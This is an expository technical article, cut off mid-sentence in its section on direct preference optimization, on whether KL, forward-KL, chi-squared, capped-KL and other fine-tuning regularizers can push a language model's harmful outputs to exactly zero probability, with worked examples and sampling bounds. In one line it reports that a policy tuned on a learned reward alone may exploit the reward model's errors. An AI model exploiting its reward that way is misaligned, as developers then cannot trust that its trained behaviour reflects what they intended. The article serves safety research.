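# Which fine-tuning regularizers can drive a language model's harmful outputs to exactly zero probability

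## What zero probability means in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every text that could follow it. After initial training on large amounts of text, developers fine-tune the model by adjusting its weights so that it answers questions, refuses dangerous requests and behaves as people prefer. The training objective usually includes a regularizer, a term that penalizes the new model for differing from the old one. Fine-tuning can make harmful text much less likely. Whether it can reduce the probability to exactly zero depends on the regularizer, how the network computes probabilities, and the program that samples text from them.

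### From logits to whole outputs

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network condenses the text so far into a vector and compares it with a stored vector for each token. The comparison yields one real number per token, the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ of a vocabulary of $V$ tokens into probabilities:

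$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number, often 1, and lower values concentrate the probability on the top tokens. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with three tokens whose logits are 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035. At temperature 0.1, the third token's probability falls to about $9 \times 10^{-14}$, which a table would usually round to 0.

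Because the exponential of a finite number is always positive, a softmax gives a token zero probability only if the token's logit is minus infinity, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out. A network with finite weights and activations does not compute minus infinity, so it gives every token a positive probability. If every logit lies between $-M$ and $M$, then at temperature 1 that probability is at least $1/(1 + (V-1)e^{2M})$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. Further training can reduce this lower bound by increasing $M$, but the bound is positive for any given set of weights with bounded logits.

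Whole outputs inherit this property. The probability of an output $y$ with $T$ tokens is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each token given the tokens before it and one for the special token that ends the text:

$$p(y) = p(\text{end} \mid y_1 \dots y_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

The probability of a finite text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the preceding tokens, so it is zero only if one of those probabilities is zero. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, which makes every finite sequence possible. A text of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, still has a probability of only about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Harmless answers can be this improbable too, so the probability of a single text is a poor guide to safety. The relevant quantity is the total probability of the harmful set, meaning all the outputs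 that developers want to make impossible for a given prompt. That total is exactly zero only if every output in the set contains at least one token with probability zero.

A language model does not assign a sequence exactly zero probability just because the sequence never appears in its training data. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, cuts a given string the same way every time. In an example from *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024), it cuts "catt" into "cat" and "t", so the sequence "c", "at", "t" never appears in tokenized text and its true probability is provably zero. Trained models give such sequences a very low probability, but the softmax keeps it above zero. The paper therefore overwrites the probability with zero afterwards. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues,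 2024) concludes more generally that fine-tuning alone never reduces a sequence's probability to zero.

### Support and the reference model

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero. A softmax network has full support over the finite texts that the generation rules allow (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *The Invisible Leash?*).

Fine-tuning starts from a frozen copy of the model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and produces a new distribution over outputs, the policy $\pi$. Many methods aim at a policy that maximizes

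$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(y)$ is a reward, a number that scores the output, $D$ is the regularizer and the penalty weight $\beta > 0$ scales the charge. Suppose that a prompt has just three possible outputs and that someone proposes a policy which deletes the harmful one:

| Output | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\pi$ | Ratio $u = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
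|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Refusal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Harmful answer | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

A distribution $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, written $P \ll Q$, if every output that is impossible under $Q$ is also impossible under $P$. A policy $\pi$ that satisfies $\pi \ll \pi_{\text{ref}}$ can therefore give zero probability to outputs that the reference model can produce, but it can't add outputs that the reference model can't produce. In the table, $\pi \ll \pi_{\text{ref}}$ holds because no output is impossible under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The converse, $\pi_{\text{ref}} \ll \pi$, fails because the harmful answer is impossible under $\pi$ but possible under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the two columns were swapped, so that fine-tuning started from a model that can't give the harmful answer, a new policy that gave it probability 0.1 would violate $\pi \ll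 \pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that the best policy under the most common regularizer, the KL divergence, gives positive probability only to outputs that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can produce. This condition, called absolute continuity, leaves open whether the best policy can produce everything that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can, which needs a separate argument. When the reference model is a softmax network with full support, absolute continuity rules out no policy, not even one that gives every harmful output zero probability.

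The same one-way condition appears when researchers measure rare harmful outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) draw samples from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweight each sample by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The estimate is correct only if the unsafe version can produce every output the original can, though it may also produce others. If the original can produce a harmful output that the unsafe version can't, that output will never enter the sample, and the estimate will miss that part of the risk.

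Most of the regularizers in use belong to one family. An f-divergence takes a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, its generator, and averages it under the reference model:

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

This form of the definition assumes $\pi \ll \pi_{\text{ref}}$, since otherwise the ratio would divide by zero. If the policy equals the reference model, every ratio is 1 and the penalty is 0. The generator $f(u) = u \ln u$, with $0 \ln 0$ counted as 0, gives reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the usual penalty in preference tuning. For the policy in the table, reverse KL is $0.5 \times 1.2 \times \ln 1.2 \approx 0.109$, and the chi-squared divergence, with $f(u) = (u-1)^2$, is 0.12. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, with generator $-\ln u$, is infinite because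 the harmful answer has a ratio of 0.

So forward KL rules out giving a harmful output zero probability, at any penalty weight and with any finite rewards. Reverse KL and chi-squared both impose only a finite penalty for doing so. That doesn't guarantee that the best policy gives the output zero probability, and the two regularizers differ on whether it can.

### Exactly zero, tending to zero, too small to see

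People use "zero" loosely for three situations, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

An output with a probability of exactly zero never appears, no matter how many times the model is sampled. Establishing that an output has zero probability requires examining how the model produces its distribution.

A probability can also approach zero during training without reaching it. If a model chooses between two tokens whose logits differ by $g$, the less likely one has probability $1/(1+e^g)$, which is about $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ at $g = 10$ and $2 \times 10^{-9}$ at $g = 20$. An objective that keeps rewarding a wider gap pushes this probability toward zero, but it stays positive at any finite gap, and real training runs stop. Similarly, as the temperature is lowered toward zero, the top token's probability approaches one, but the other tokens keep some probability at any positive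 temperature.

Finally, a probability may be too small for a given test to detect. Angell and colleagues show how much a test can miss. They gave five safety-fine-tuned models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat a model's safety training). They first took one answer per request by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, and then drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.

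| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its errors matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of safe requests. Even if every flag on Olmo's answers were a mistake, an error rate of about 2 in 100,000, uniform across requests, would account for them all. The same rate would explain only 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, so most of that increase is real unless the judge errs far more often on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

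### What a clean test can show

Suppose that a tester draws $n$ independent outputs and finds none harmful. Let $s$ be the true probability that a single output is harmful. The chance of a clean run is $(1-s)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $s$ is the value at which a clean run would have had a chance of only 5%:

$$(1-s)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \le \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

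The inequality holds because $1 - e^{-a} \le a$ for $a \ge 0$. Wu and colleagues use "empirical support" for the questions a model solves at least once in a fixed number of samples. They calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, the upper limit on the probability of success is about $3.7 \times 10^{-4}$. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million samples with no harmful output. Sampling cannot prove that an output is impossible, because no finite number of samples brings the limit to zero.

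The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. If every sample comes from one prompt, it bounds the rate for that prompt at the sampling settings used, such as temperature. If each sample comes from a new prompt drawn at random, it bounds the average rate over such prompts, and a few of them may have much higher rates.

A low limit may not be low enough for a deployed model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. At a rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful output in a million samples is

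$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$$

If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the expected number of harmful outputs in a million samples is 1. The chance of seeing at least one is only 63%, because some batches of a million contain two or more and others contain none. After three million samples the chance is 95%. This matches the 3/n rule, which says that seeing no harmful outputs in $n$ samples puts a 95% upper confidence bound of about $3/n$ on their probability. When queries carry different risks $p_1, \dots, p_n$, Jones and colleagues replace the power $(1 - p)^n$ with a product, so the chance of at least one harmful output is $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$. This is zero only if every $p_i$ is zero.

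Some methods can estimate smaller probabilities than plain sampling can. The reweighting method of Angell and colleagues can estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to the riskiest in a large deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. Their method takes the logarithm of each query's probability of producing harmful output, so it assumes that this probability is above zero.

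### Where a zero can arise

The easiest way to give a token exactly zero probability is through the sampler, the program that picks the next token from the network's scores, or logits. The sampler can set the token's logit to minus infinity before it draws. *FlashSampling* (2026) describes a common way of drawing, the Gumbel-max trick, which adds random noise to every logit and picks the token with the largest sum. A logit of minus infinity stays at minus infinity whatever noise is added, so that token is never picked. But the weights are unchanged, so anyone who runs them with a sampler that skips this step can get the token again.

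Computer arithmetic can also produce zeros by accident. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) analyzes how exponentials in the softmax underflow, meaning they become 0 because they are too small for the number format to hold. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) describes the same effect during training, when a token's logit falls too far below the top logit. A gap of about 17 is enough in 16-bit half precision, and about 104 in 32-bit single precision. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) traces an unexpected loss of variety in one class of text generators to 32-bit random numbers, whose limited precision cut off the unlikely tokens. It found no notable problem when models generate token by token. Because all these zeros depend on the number format and can vanish when it changes, they can't support a safety guarantee.

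The network's output layer can also produce zeros if its designers replace softmax with another function. Sparsemax returns the probability distribution nearest to the vector of logits, which often has some entries equal to 0. For the logits 3, 2 and 0, it returns 1, 0 and 0. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) trains language models with entmax, a family that includes both softmax and sparsemax. Every member except softmax can give some words exactly zero probability in the model's own output distribution. Softmax remains the usual choice, in part because, unlike sparsemax, it is smooth everywhere.

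The remaining place where a zero can occur is the optimum of the training objective, which is the policy that would score best if training could choose any distribution. A softmax network can approach a policy with zeros but never equal it. Still, training pushes the network toward the optimum, and the regularizer determines whether the optimum can contain zeros. Ji and colleagues derive the condition for an optimal distribution over tokens, and it also holds for whole outputs. All outputs with positive probability under the optimal policy must have the same marginal value, counting both the reward and the change in the penalty. An output can have zero probability only if shifting a small amount of probability to it from the others would not improve the objective. Whether a harmful output with a low reward gets zero probability therefore depends on how much that shift would reduce the penalty.

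## The KL penalty: why harmful outputs shrink but stay possible

If the rewards are finite, the best policy under reverse KL gives a positive probability to every harmful output that the reference model can produce. Oddly, removing those outputs completely would lower the training objective only slightly.

### The objective and its optimum

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to score answers roughly as human raters would. They then tune the language model to raise that score. With reverse KL written out, the objective for a single prompt is

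$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The penalty is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is usually included because a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

The best policy has a closed form, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives by turning the whole objective into one KL divergence. Multiply each reference probability by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, then divide by the total $Z$ so that the results sum to 1:

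$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta \ln Z$. If we put this in place of $r(y)$ in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the same identity. The identity also implies that any other policy falls short of the optimal value by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

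*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero. This finds the best policy among those that give every output positive probability. Policies that give some outputs zero probability lie on the boundary, where the derivative test doesn't apply, so the derivation also needs the objective's concavity to rule out a better policy there. The KL identity covers the boundary without further argument.

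A finite reward makes the factor $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ in the formula positive, so $\pi^*(y)$ is positive exactly where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is positive. (With infinitely many possible outputs, $Z$ must also be finite, which an upper limit on the rewards ensures.) Every output that the reference model can produce therefore remains possible at the optimum, which absolute continuity alone did not guarantee.

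Under the formula, two outputs with the same reward also keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, as *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes for correct answers to reasoning problems. So if all harmful outputs have one reward and all safe outputs have another, we can treat each group as a single output.

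### A running example

Suppose that the reference model gives the harmful set a total probability of $p = 0.01$. Safe outputs have reward 1 and harmful outputs have reward 0, so the reward gap $\Delta$ is 1, and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1. Write $q$ for the probability of the harmful set under the optimum. The closed form multiplies the odds of harm by $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{-\Delta/\beta} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\, e^{-10} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \approx 4.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

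*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this equation for two-valued rewards. It shows that if the reference model's success rate is strictly between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's success rate is too.

Tuning has made the harmful set about 22,000 times less likely. It would still turn up about once in 2.2 million answers, and a service that answered a billion such prompts a day would produce around 460 harmful answers daily. The penalty weight makes an enormous difference to these numbers, though it never changes a positive probability into zero:

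| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Harmful probability at the optimum | Answers per harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0037 | 270 |
| 0.5 | 0.0014 | 730 |
| 0.1 | $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2.2 million |
| 0.05 | $2.1 \times 10^{-11}$ | 48 billion |
| 0.01 | $3.8 \times 10^{-46}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{45}$ |

Developers can also reduce $q$ by widening the reward gap at a fixed $\beta$. Once $q$ is small, each further tenfold reduction requires widening the gap by $\beta \ln 10 \approx 2.3\beta$, which is 0.23 here. Reducing $q$ to one in a trillion would require a gap of about 2.3 instead of 1.

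Numbers as small as those in the last rows depend on a reward model that scores every harmful output correctly. Suppose it wrongly gives reward 1 to one percent of the harmful set, and these misscored outputs have a total probability of 0.0001 under the reference model. The optimal policy then leaves their probability at about 0.0001, which is over 200 times that of all the correctly scored harmful outputs combined. Lowering $\beta$ doesn't help, because the misscored outputs get the same reward as the safe answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that KL control limits how far a policy can move on a faulty reward but doesn't repair the reward.

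The result also depends on how the objective counts successes. Matrenok and colleagues study pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent answers succeeds. Researchers use it as a training objective to stop a model from concentrating on a few familiar solutions. Its optimum has the same exponential form, with the penalty weight $\beta$ replaced by

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k\,q^{k-1}}$$

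where $q$ is now the failure probability at the new optimum. When failures are already rare, $q^{k-1}$ is tiny and the effective penalty is large. If "success" means a safe answer and $k = 2$, the running example's harmful probability falls only from 1% to about 0.85%. One safe answer out of two is nearly guaranteed at the start, so the objective gives little reason to move. This would be a poor objective for safety training, where every answer has to be safe.

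### Deletion is cheap, and the optimum still avoids it

Consider what it would cost to delete the harmful set outright. The least disruptive way is to set its probability to zero and scale up everything else by the same factor, $1/(1-p)$. Every remaining output then has the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} = 1/(1-p)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{del}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \ln\frac{1}{1-p} = -\ln(1-p)$$

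Any other policy that gives the same set of outputs zero probability has a higher KL. The policy in the earlier table, which moved all of the harmful answer's 0.1 probability to the helpful answer, has a KL of 0.109 nats. Sharing that 0.1 between the helpful answer and the refusal in proportion to their reference probabilities lowers the KL to 0.105 nats.

For $p = 0.01$ the cost is 0.01005 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is a charge of about 0.001, and deletion raises the expected reward by 0.01, from 0.99 to 1. Deletion therefore beats the reference model comfortably. It just doesn't beat the optimum. By the identity above, the deleted policy falls short by

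$$\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{del}} \,\|\, \pi^*) = -\beta \ln(1-q) \approx \beta q \approx 4.6 \times 10^{-8}$$

So deleting the harmful outputs would lower the objective, whose value is close to 1, by about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ and still achieve 99.9995% of the improvement available over the reference model.

Why doesn't the optimum go the last step? The reason is the slope of the penalty near zero. Suppose that the harmful probability is currently $q$ and we raise it slightly, taking the difference from the safe outputs. The objective changes at the rate

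$$\frac{dJ}{dq} = -\Delta + \beta \ln\frac{p\,(1-q)}{(1-p)\,q}$$

The first term, the reward lost per unit of probability, is always 1 in the running example. The second term, the reduction in the penalty from moving back towards the reference model, grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0.

| Current harmful probability $q$ | Penalty saved per unit added | Reward lost per unit added | Better to |
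|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.23 | 1 | lower $q$ |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.69 | 1 | lower $q$ |
| $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1.00 | 1 | stay |
| $10^{-10}$ | 1.84 | 1 | raise $q$ |
| $10^{-20}$ | 4.15 | 1 | raise $q$ |

The derivative of the KL penalty with respect to an output's probability $\pi$ is $\beta(\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + 1)$, which falls to minus infinity as $\pi$ goes to 0. Raising a harmful output's probability slightly above zero therefore reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the expected reward, however large the finite reward gap. The other divergences have different slopes at zero, and this slope determines which of them allow exact zeros.

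The rate at which the penalty falls as $q$ rises from 0 is infinite at first, but the total reduction is tiny. The rate grows only logarithmically as $q$ shrinks, while the amount of probability it applies to shrinks in proportion to $q$. Restoring the harmful set from 0 to $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$ reduces the penalty by about $5.0 \times 10^{-7}$ and the reward by about $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$, which leaves the net gain of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ given above. The result is mathematically exact, but it doesn't show that the incentive is strong, and any real error in the reward would outweigh it.

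### A cap on KL behaves differently

Developers can also control drift with a hard limit instead of a penalty, by maximizing the expected reward subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon$. The two forms are not equivalent when it comes to driving probabilities to exactly zero, though textbooks often treat them as interchangeable because each binding limit corresponds to some penalty weight.

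In the running example, the highest possible expected reward is 1, and only a policy that never produces harmful outputs reaches it. The smallest KL divergence from the reference model that such a policy can have is $-\ln(0.99) \approx 0.01005$ nats. If the cap on KL divergence is at least that large, every optimal policy gives harmful outputs zero probability, whereas a KL penalty with any positive coefficient $\beta$ leaves them possible.

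The two optima are very close together. The penalized optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ has a KL of 0.010045 nats, so a cap of that size produces the same policy, which gives the harmful set a probability of $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$. Raising the cap by another $5 \times 10^{-6}$ nats lowers that probability to exactly zero, but it also lowers the matching penalty weight from 0.1 to 0, which means there is no longer a penalty.

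The example makes a cap look better than it is because it gives every safe answer the same reward. Suppose instead that helpful answers have probability 0.5 and reward 1, refusals have probability 0.49 and reward 0.9, and harmful answers again have probability 0.01 and reward 0. With the same cap of 0.01005 nats, the best policy uses part of the allowed KL divergence to shift probability from refusals to helpful answers, so the harmful probability falls only to about 0.16%. It reaches zero when the cap is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, but then refusals also have zero probability under the best policy.

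A learned reward model usually gives a different score to every answer. If a single text has the highest score, the optimum under a KL cap gives other outputs zero probability only when the cap is large enough to allow all the probability to go to that text. For a text of 200 tokens, each with probability one half under the reference model, this requires a cap of 139 nats. Under a smaller cap, the optimum has the exponential form and every output stays possible. A cap therefore helps to remove harmful outputs completely only when the reward does no more than separate acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones.

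*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* caps the average KL divergence over prompts, so a larger divergence on some prompts leaves less for the others. Suppose that 99% of prompts have a harmful probability of 0.01 and the remaining 1%, perhaps successful jailbreaks, have 0.9. Removing all harmful outputs requires a divergence of 2.3 nats on each prompt in the 1%, and an average of 0.033 nats over all prompts. If the average is capped at 0.01005 nats, full removal is impossible. The optimum then applies the same positive penalty weight to every prompt, so even the prompts that started at 0.01 keep some harmful probability.

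Some theoretical work assumes that policies inside such a limit stay well covered by the reference model. The condition in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) caps the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which restricts how much more likely an output can become but does not rule out deletion. Deleting the harmful outputs gives them a ratio of 0 and everything else a ratio of 1.0101, which satisfies any cap above 1.0101.

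### Other ways for the optimum to reach zero

The support result holds when the reward is finite, $\beta$ is positive, the reference model can produce the harmful output, and the penalty applies to the full distribution. If any one of these conditions fails, the harmful output's probability can be exactly zero.

**A reward of minus infinity** gives an output zero probability at every $\beta$ in the closed form, because $\exp(-\infty) = 0$. This amounts to a hard constraint. A very low finite reward still leaves the probability above zero. In the running example, a reward of $-10$ for harmful outputs leaves them a probability of about $1.7 \times 10^{-50}$. An infinite reward is also hard to train with directly. A softmax network gives every harmful output some probability, so every network would score minus infinity and the objective could not be used to compare them. SafeDPO, a later method,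 avoids this problem by changing the training loss.

Zhao observes that as the penalty weight $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the reference model can produce. In the limit, every output below the top score has zero probability, including harmless ones. At $\beta = 0$, there may be many optima. With a two-valued reward, a policy that always gives the same safe refusal scores as well as one that keeps the reference model's full variety of safe answers. For this reason, Matrenok and colleagues call KL regularization "a prerequisite for non-degenerate optimal policies."

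**A reference model that already gives zero.** The closed form multiplies by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so a zero there survives any finite reward. With several reference models, one zero is enough. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* derives the optimum when the objective includes a weighted sum of KL penalties, one per reference model. The single reference probability becomes a product of powers:

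$$\pi^*(y) \propto \exp(r(y)/\beta) \prod_{i} \pi_{\text{ref},i}(y)^{\alpha_i}$$

where the positive weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1. If one of these distributions excludes an output, the product is zero however small that distribution's weight is. An ordinary softmax model can't play this role, because it has full support. Developers would need a reference distribution with an explicit filter, and they would have to know which outputs to filter.

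Reverse KL is the sum of three parts. One compares the total harmful probability under the fine-tuned and reference models, and the other two compare how probability is spread within the safe outputs and within the harmful ones. In the running example, the first part keeps the harmful probability above zero. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a conditional regularizer, CoKL, that does not anchor incorrect responses to the reference model. If a penalty compares only the spread within the safe outputs, reducing the total harmful probability adds no penalty, and the running example's optimum sets that total to exactly zero for any positive $\beta$. The optimum also keeps the reference model's variety of safe answers, which removing the penalty altogether does not guarantee.

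### With no penalty, the probability falls like 1/t

If developers remove the penalty altogether, the optimum gives harmful outputs zero probability. A softmax network can only approach it. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out how quickly this happens when each output has its own freely adjustable logit and each training step uses the exact gradient. For output $a$ with logit $\theta_a$, the gradient is

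$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_a}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a) - \bar r\bigr)$$

where $\bar r$ is the current average reward. The factor $\pi(a)$ slows everything down. As a bad output becomes rarer, the push on its logit becomes weaker in the same proportion.

In the running example with one safe and one harmful output, each step lowers the harmful logit by $\eta q(1-q)$ and raises the safe one by the same amount, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When $q$ is small, a step changes $q$ by about $-2\eta q^2$, and therefore

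$$q_t \approx \frac{1}{1/q_0 + 2\eta t}$$

Starting from 0.01 with $\eta = 1$, the harmful probability falls to about $5 \times 10^{-4}$ after 1,000 steps and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ after a million. It takes about 1.1 million steps to reach $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$, its value at the penalized optimum.

Mei and colleagues prove that this rate holds generally. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards, the expected reward stays at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$ below its maximum once $t$ is large enough, for any learning rate up to 1. With two outputs and rewards of 1 and 0, this shortfall equals the probability of the harmful output, so that probability is at least $1/(6t)$ for large $t$. They also prove an upper bound on the shortfall that shrinks like $1/t$, with a constant that depends on the starting point.

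That constant can be large. One of their examples has three actions with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Gradient ascent first moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to escape it, because the gradient pushes an output up whenever its reward exceeds the current average. So a moderately harmful answer can also become more likely early in training if most alternatives are worse.

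Adding a penalty changes the policy that training converges to, and can also improve the rate of convergence near that policy. Mei and colleagues show that an entropy bonus, which favors spread-out policies, makes convergence exponentially fast while keeping every action's probability above a positive floor. The KL-penalized objective is the same as the entropy-regularized one with $\beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ added to the reward. Exponential convergence can still be slow in practice. Close to the optimum of the running example, the remaining error in the logits shrinks by only about one part in eleven million per step. After 1.1 million steps of plain gradient ascent, the penalized policy has a harmful probability of about $2 \times 10^{-6}$, several times its eventual value.

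Other update rules avoid this slowdown. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, analyze natural policy gradient, the prototype for PPO, a widely used method for tuning language models. With exact gradients it adds $\eta r(a)$ to each logit at every step, without the factor $\pi(a)$. After $t$ steps from the reference model, the policy is

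$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(\eta t\, r(y))$$

This is the KL-penalized optimum with $\beta = 1/(\eta t)$. Ten steps at $\eta = 1$ with no penalty produce the running example's probability of $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$. So a developer who drops the penalty and stops after a finite number of steps can end up with the same policy as one who keeps it, and harmful outputs remain possible.

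The same paper proves that when training relies on sampled outputs and rewards are positive, natural policy gradient has a positive probability of converging on any of the available actions, including the worst. An action sampled early gains probability, so it is sampled more often and gains still more. Plain softmax policy gradient is slower but still converges to the best action in probability.

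These results assume a table of independent logits. In a language model, the same weights determine the probabilities of many outputs, so training on one answer also changes the probabilities of others, and the exact rates no longer apply. Every output still has a positive probability, because the probabilities come from a softmax.

### How common the penalty is in 2026

The KL penalty remains the default in RLHF, and the November 29, 2026 version of Lambert's book describes a KL distance to a reference model as part of most implementations. Training code estimates this distance from the outputs that the model generates, by subtracting the reference model's log-probability of each token from the new model's. An output that the model never generates in training therefore contributes nothing to the estimate. If harmful outputs have a total probability of $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$ on a prompt, a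 run would need millions of samples from that prompt before the estimate directly reflected the penalty's effect on them.

Developers who train models on reasoning problems have moved further away from the KL penalty. Their reward usually comes from checking the answer to a mathematics or programming problem, and this check is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among the projects that removed the penalty to let the model explore more during longer runs. Matrenok and colleagues report that researchers still disagree, since others find that a well-designed KL term improves both reasoning performance and stability.

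## Direct preference optimization: rejected answers pushed towards zero without limit

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, tunes a language model on pairs of answers without training a separate reward model. Its loss comes from the KL-penalized objective and has the same optimum, where harmful outputs are rare but possible, if raters sometimes disagree about which answer is better. If raters always prefer one answer to another, the implied reward gap is infinite, and the loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability goes to zero.

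### From the KL optimum to a loss on pairs

Each training example consists of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The usual assumption about raters is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\bigl(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

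A reward gap of 0 means that raters split evenly between two answers, and a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer the better one. That share reaches 100% only if the gap is infinite.

RLHF fits a reward model to these comparisons and then tunes the policy against it. DPO merges the two steps. As Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the closed-form KL optimum lets us write the reward in terms of the policy, $r(y) = \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta \ln Z$. If we substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model, the term $\beta \ln Z$ is the same for both answers and cancels. The loss for one pair is then

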